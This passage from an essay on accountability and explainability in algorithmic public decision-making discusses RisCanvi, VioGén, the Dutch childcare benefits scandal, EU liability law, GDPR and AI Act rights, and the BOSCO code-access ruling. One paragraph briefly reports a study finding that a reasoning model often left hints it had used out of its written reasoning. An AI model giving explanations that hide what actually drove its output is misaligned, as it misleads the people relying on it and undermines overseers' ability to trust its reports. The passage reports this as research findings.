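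Catalan prisons have used the RisCanvi algorithm since 2009 to rate risks such as a prisoner committing another violent offence or breaking the terms of a leave permit. Staff can change the rating, and prison boards and judges consider it when deciding on leave or parole. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff departed from the algorithm's rating in 3.2% of cases.

These figures are lower than one would expect if reviewers were reaching their own conclusions, but they don't prove that reviewers approve the tool's ratings without scrutiny. If a tool were right 97 times out of 100, a perfect reviewer would change three ratings. Judging the review would require knowing whether the changed ratings turned out better than the originals, which the rate of changes doesn't measure. The figures also predate VioGén 2, which police have used since January 2025 and which abolished the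 "negligible" level.

In 2016 Stefany González Escarramán, who lived near Seville, went to the police after her husband punched and choked her. As the New York Times reported in *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024), VioGén rated her risk as negligible. The next day a judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's clean record. Her husband killed her about a month later. The judge was supposed to check the police assessment independently, but used its result as evidence.

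The newspaper also reported that 55 of 98 murdered women in a judicial review had been scored as low or negligible risk. About 83% of all active cases had such scores, so on these numbers a woman with a higher score was nearly four times as likely to be killed as a woman with a lower one. The comparison is rough, because the deaths and the active cases cover different periods, and protection probably saved some of the women with high scores. VioGén does seem to separate more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones, but too imprecisely for a low score to justify sending a woman home.

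In 2020 the family won a judgment against the Spanish state for failing to assess the risk properly and protect her. The court could hold the state liable without first deciding whether the officer, the judge or the formula was most to blame, and the officers did not become scapegoats. Elish's pattern is therefore not inevitable. A score can even protect an official from blame, because accepting it is less risky for the official than overruling it and turning out to be wrong.

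Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. Green concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty tools. He wants agencies to justify a system and show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt it, and he wants the public to be able to review their reasons. His proposal is very close to Innerarity's supervision in advance, but it usefully adds a test of the human reviewers.

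### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Humans were involved at every stage of the Dutch childcare benefits case, which is hard to reconcile with Innerarity's remark that a human would have understood the claimants at once. Between about 2005 and 2019, the tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay benefits they could not afford to return. Parents who had failed to pay a small part of their own contribution could lose the whole year's benefit.

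From 2013 the administration used a self-learning model to select applications for checks. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. An official then reviewed the high-scoring files but received no information about why the model had selected them, so the human in the loop could not properly review its selections. But legislators wrote the law on repayment, and judges rejected the parents' appeals. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the demands for full repayment until October 2019.

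| Who | Part in the harm | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tax administration | Selected people partly by nationality and demanded full repayment | Data protection fines of €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022, the second for a fraud blacklist |
| Ministers | Pursued a hard line on fraud and reacted late | A junior finance minister resigned in 2019 and the whole cabinet in January 2021 |
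| Parliament | Passed the strict rules and called for tougher action on fraud | Criticism from its own inquiries |
| Council of State | Upheld full repayment for years | A public apology |
| Individual officials | Applied the policy | No prosecutions |

The cabinet's resignation was weaker accountability than it appeared, because Mark Rutte, the prime minister who resigned, also led the next government. In January 2021, prosecutors declined to open a criminal case. They held that the tax administration was immune as part of the state, and they saw no grounds for pursuing individual officials. The parents received compensation, in most cases at least €30,000, but many waited years for it. Taxpayers paid for both the compensation and the fines.

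In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax administration, warned in an internal memo that the administration had acted unlawfully towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the warning. People knew enough to stop, so López Blanco's view explains more here than the gap Matthias described. Yet naming those people produced little accountability, because each institution could point to another. Officials cited the law, judges thought the law left them no choice, and members of parliament had relied on ministers for information. Innerarity's preference for examining institutions over individual intentions suits this case well, provided that it is not also used to excuse everybody.

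### European liability law

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a provider or user had breached a duty of care, the court could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the breach led to the harmful output. This would have helped with the problem of many hands, since victims often cannot see inside the system to prove what caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it completed the withdrawal that October. Each country's law therefore still governs claims that depend on somebody's fault.

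The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, did survive. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not clearly cover software.

The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must take into account a product's ability to learn after its release, and a manufacturer remains liable for a defect that arises later from software or updates under its control. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. If several businesses are liable for the same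 damage, each is liable for all of it.

This closes much of Matthias's gap for physical injuries. The manufacturer of a learning machine must pay even if nobody could fairly blame the manufacturer, although member states may keep a defence for defects that could not have been discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

The directive does much less for someone wrongly refused housing benefit by software, and it would have helped the Dutch parents little. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim on their own. The directive is also aimed at manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain, so an office that only uses a supplier's program will usually fall outside it.

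Such a claimant has to appeal against the decision, sue the state under national law or use data protection law. Data protection law already contains the rule that Innerarity's theory requires, because it makes organisations that are responsible for the same unlawful processing of personal data jointly and severally liable. But the claimant first has to find out that the processing was unlawful.

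## What citizens need in order to understand and challenge a decision

A refused claimant has to learn how the software reached its result before they can show that the processing was unlawful. Often they can't, because the people a system affects cannot see or understand how it works. Innerarity (2021), in *Making the black box society transparent*, concludes that no individual can understand such complex systems alone and that people can understand them only collectively. This conclusion is useful to a society that wants to supervise its software, but it is less clear how it helps the claimant.

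### Kinds of opacity

The article begins with the observation that smart devices have made much of society unknown to the people who live in it. People demand transparency to reduce this ignorance. Innerarity thinks we cannot judge that demand until we distinguish the kinds of opacity, which the 2025 book lists as intentional, objective and emergent.

Intentional opacity is secrecy. A bank may hide its scoring formula from competitors, or from applicants who might tailor their answers to it. Objective opacity comes from the system's complexity, which even someone with permission to see everything may not be able to understand. Emergent opacity appears as a system learns, and even its designers may be unable to explain why it scored one file above another. *How the machine thinks* has a similar list but includes technical illiteracy, which is probably the easiest kind to overcome, since a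 claimant who cannot read code can ask someone who can.

Disclosure ends secrecy but not the other kinds of opacity. Innerarity writes of a "myth of visibility" and stresses that algorithms are social, change over time and have many authors. For example, the published code of a benefits system would not show how caseworkers treat people with high scores. The version online in May might differ from the one that refused a claim in March, and perhaps no single programmer could explain all of it. *Seeing without knowing* lists ten such limits of transparency and questions whether opening a black box would ever be enough. According to Urteaga, Innerarity wants a new "architecture of justification and control" that would let people examine automated decisions critically.

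Kroll (2018) argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that talk of black boxes overstates how hard software is to examine. People build software for a purpose, and others can examine that purpose and compare the software's inputs with its outputs. ProPublica did roughly this with COMPAS without seeing its formula. Emergent opacity is therefore a smaller obstacle to checking a system's overall results than to explaining a single refusal.

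Innerarity then turns to explainable AI, a set of methods for giving understandable reasons for a system's output. Some estimate which facts about a person counted most, and others fit a simple model to the complex one's behaviour. These explanations help people who could not use the code itself, but they may be false. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. Human officials also give false reasons, but they usually feel some pressure to apply a stated reason to the next case. A generated explanation need not affect how the system treats anyone else.

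### Collective understanding and one person's reasons

Innerarity finally argues that understanding should be a collective task, because individuals are overburdened and many resign themselves to technology they cannot follow. We already deal with medicines this way. Hardly any patients could assess a clinical trial, but regulators, doctors and journalists can together discover that a drug is dangerous. *No democracy without comprehension* applies the same reasoning to politics in general, and recommends cooperation and organised collective intelligence over less democratic ways of coping with complexity.

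In the UNESCO report, Innerarity describes audits of algorithms as one way for the people to exercise their sovereignty. He also suggests civil society organisations that monitor algorithms, ethics committees inside companies, and public agencies that supervise each phase of a technology's life. A company's committee can see the system but depends on the company, and independent outside monitors may not get access. A public agency can have legal powers but may hesitate to use them against the government that funds it.

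Innerarity says little in the report about what powers any of them should have. He mentions contestability only as something audits should ensure. He includes the appeal mechanisms in his summary of UNESCO's earlier Recommendation, but he does not specify a judge, a deadline or a power to reverse the decision.

This is a serious omission, because an audit could find that a benefits system is right 97% of the time and still leave a wrongly refused claimant with no idea what happened. In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, the philosopher Bram Vaassen argues that when an opaque system makes life-changing decisions, people cannot see what they could do to affect the outcome, and so they lose some of their ability to shape their lives. He thinks they can probably get enough transparency without anyone having to examine the system's inner workings.

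Innerarity's conclusion is still compatible with claimants' need for reasons in their own cases, because they usually need auditors to check whether those reasons are true. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, also proposes a "public advocate" to represent collective interests, which explainable AI tends to neglect in favour of individual ones.

### A refused loan

An example shows how transparency, explainability and contestability differ. Suppose a bank gives every applicant 400 points, adds one point for each €10 of monthly income, subtracts one for each €50 of debt, and lends to anyone with at least 480. An applicant earns €1,800 a month and owes €4,500, but a credit register still lists a €1,500 loan she has repaid. The bank therefore counts €6,000 of debt, gives her 460 points and refuses her a loan.

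The bank is being transparent if it publishes its formula. She can then calculate that she should have 490 points, so she knows that something went wrong, but not what. If the model had learned thousands of weights, she would need help even to do the calculation.

Explainability means that the bank can give her understandable reasons. It might tell her that she would have received the loan with recorded debts of €5,000 instead of €6,000, and she would spot the wrong figure. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). They also work for opaque models, because the bank can change the inputs and run the model again. But the bank could just as truthfully tell her that she needed another €200 of income a month, and she might look for overtime instead of having the register corrected.

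Contestability means that she can appeal to someone with the power to correct the record and grant the loan. If the reviewer can only confirm the score, the formula and the explanation are of little use to her. She might also object to the rule itself, for example because it treats a student loan like a gambling debt. For that, she would need to appeal to a body that can change the formula for everyone.

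### Four rival views

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that the bank should not use an opaque model at all. An explanation that matched such a model perfectly could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also denies that a readable model built from well-structured data usually has to be less accurate. Her example is a model that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. On the Broward County data, these three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS.

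Innerarity can reply that a defendant who understands these rules may still object to being judged by age and sex, and that a readable model doesn't help the public if the office using it keeps it secret. Neither point justifies buying an opaque system where a simple one would do, and a benefits office should have to show that it tried a simple one first. Rudin's case for simple models is weaker for medical scans or free text, where they usually do much worse.

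Some critics of European AI policy worry that explanations will replace disclosure and protect secrecy, because whoever writes an explanation chooses what to leave out. When the European Central Bank was under pressure to be more open, it argued that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it, which left the bank in control of what people saw. A software supplier could do the same and keep its code, data and test results to itself. This objection applies to Innerarity's move from transparency to explainability if people get only explanations. The audits he proposes would answer it if the auditors can inspect the system and compare it with the explanations people received.

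Stamboliev argues in *Proposing a Postcritical AI Literacy* (2023) that explainable AI turns transparency into an engineering problem and distracts from who holds power over the technology. The people a system harms have few ways to resist it, while data experts decide what needs explaining. She does not reject explainable AI, but wants public education about AI to focus on access, empowerment and resistance. The Dutch childcare benefits case supports her, because the repayment law would still have applied to the parents even if the risk model had been readable.

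Innerarity shares Stamboliev's wish to make the subject political, and he can point out that people also need information to use whatever power they have. The parents could hardly complain that the model counted their nationality against them until they knew it did. But Stamboliev is right that information alone would not have been enough, and an ethics committee inside the tax administration would probably not have helped much either.

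In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex London argues for putting accuracy ahead of explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it still helped patients. A patient with a suspected stroke may reasonably prefer a correct diagnosis without an explanation to a worse one with an explanation.

Two citizens' juries in Britain considered this choice in 2019, as van der Veer and colleagues describe in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their results, and voted on which they preferred in each of four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and selecting people accused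 of minor offences for a rehabilitation programme.

In the medical cases the jurors favoured accuracy. In recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanations as much as accuracy or more. They thought explanations would help people improve their prospects and help others notice bias. Thirty-six people are too few to represent a country, and the exercise was based on the trade-off between accuracy and explanation that Rudin disputes. Still, the difference makes sense, because a doctor and patient want the same thing from a diagnosis, while a court and a defendant may disagree about what the system should predict.

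The juries help Innerarity's case, because they deliberated as he wants citizens to and reached a more nuanced answer than a general rule would give. They also pose a problem for him, because in the UNESCO report he calls explainability crucial for automated decisions and makes no exception for hospitals. If he trusts deliberation, he should accept that informed citizens may sometimes choose to do without explanations.

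### Rights under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people some of what Innerarity asks for. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them, so the protection is less definite for someone claiming a benefit than for someone applying for a loan.

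The word "solely" seemed to let companies avoid the rule by having an employee approve each score. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which kept the weights in its formula secret. SCHUFA maintained that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency could have refused to explain the score, and the bank would have been unable to explain it. The same reasoning could help people claiming benefits if their caseworkers nearly always follow a score, but the claimants would need evidence that the caseworkers do this.

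In February 2025 the court ruled on what a proper explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had actually been used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome, as the statement about €5,000 of debt does in the loan example. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. This partly answers the worry about secrecy, because someone outside the company can examine the information.

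Article 86 of the AI Act covers more decisions because it does not require them to be fully automated. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include assessing eligibility for public benefits and creditworthiness. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask the office or company for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not add a right to have the decision changed.

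The original start date was 2 August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation, part of the EU's "digital omnibus", postponed this to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems but left the obligations unchanged. Claimants can count on Article 86 only from December 2027, because it depends on the classification of systems as high-risk, which was part of the postponement the Commission proposed. One could still argue that the article already applies, since it is in a different chapter from the obligations the Commission proposed to postpone. Under the Act's original text, public authorities had until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

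The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the whole Act takes effect. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains that the EU has only gained time by the delay. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, whereas a claimant waiting for an explanation would object to the delay for nearly the opposite reason.

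### BOSCO and access to the code

BOSCO is a Spanish government program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, found that BOSCO refused some people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the source code in 2018. The government declined, and two lower courts upheld its decision, citing intellectual property and security.

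In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio, holding that these interests did not justify refusing access entirely. It linked access to the code with citizens' ability to scrutinise public decisions in a digital democracy. BOSCO applies criteria that people wrote into regulations, so a programmer can compare the code with the law. A learning system's code would reveal less without the trained model and its data.

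The case is good evidence for Innerarity's claim about collective understanding. A household would have seen only its own refusal, while an organisation with programmers, journalists and lawyers could look for a pattern and spend seven years pursuing it. But each household still needs its own explanation and an appeal in time for the next bill.

| Legal basis | Transparency | Explainability | Contestability |
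| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 15, after Dun & Bradstreet Austria | An authority or court can examine disputed secrets | An intelligible account of the person's own result | None directly |
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | None directly | None directly | Human intervention and a challenge, with exceptions |
| AI Act Article 86 | None for the public | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None directly |
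| BOSCO ruling | Source code of a public system | None for the individual | None directly |

Ordinary appeals to the authority and the courts fill part of the last column, though they did little for the Dutch parents. The AI Act also requires each country to have public supervisors, which meets one of the UNESCO report's recommendations.

Independent audits are a larger gap. The EU requires them every year for very large online platforms, but none of the rules in the table gives citizens a right to an audit of the system that decides on their benefits. These rules also do not let claimants jointly demand a change to a system's goal, even if every decision follows the rules. They do not provide for the public deliberation over fairness that Innerarity called for in 2023. A claimant may be able to learn that her risk score was above the threshold, but the office does not have to consult her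 or anyone like her about where to set it.
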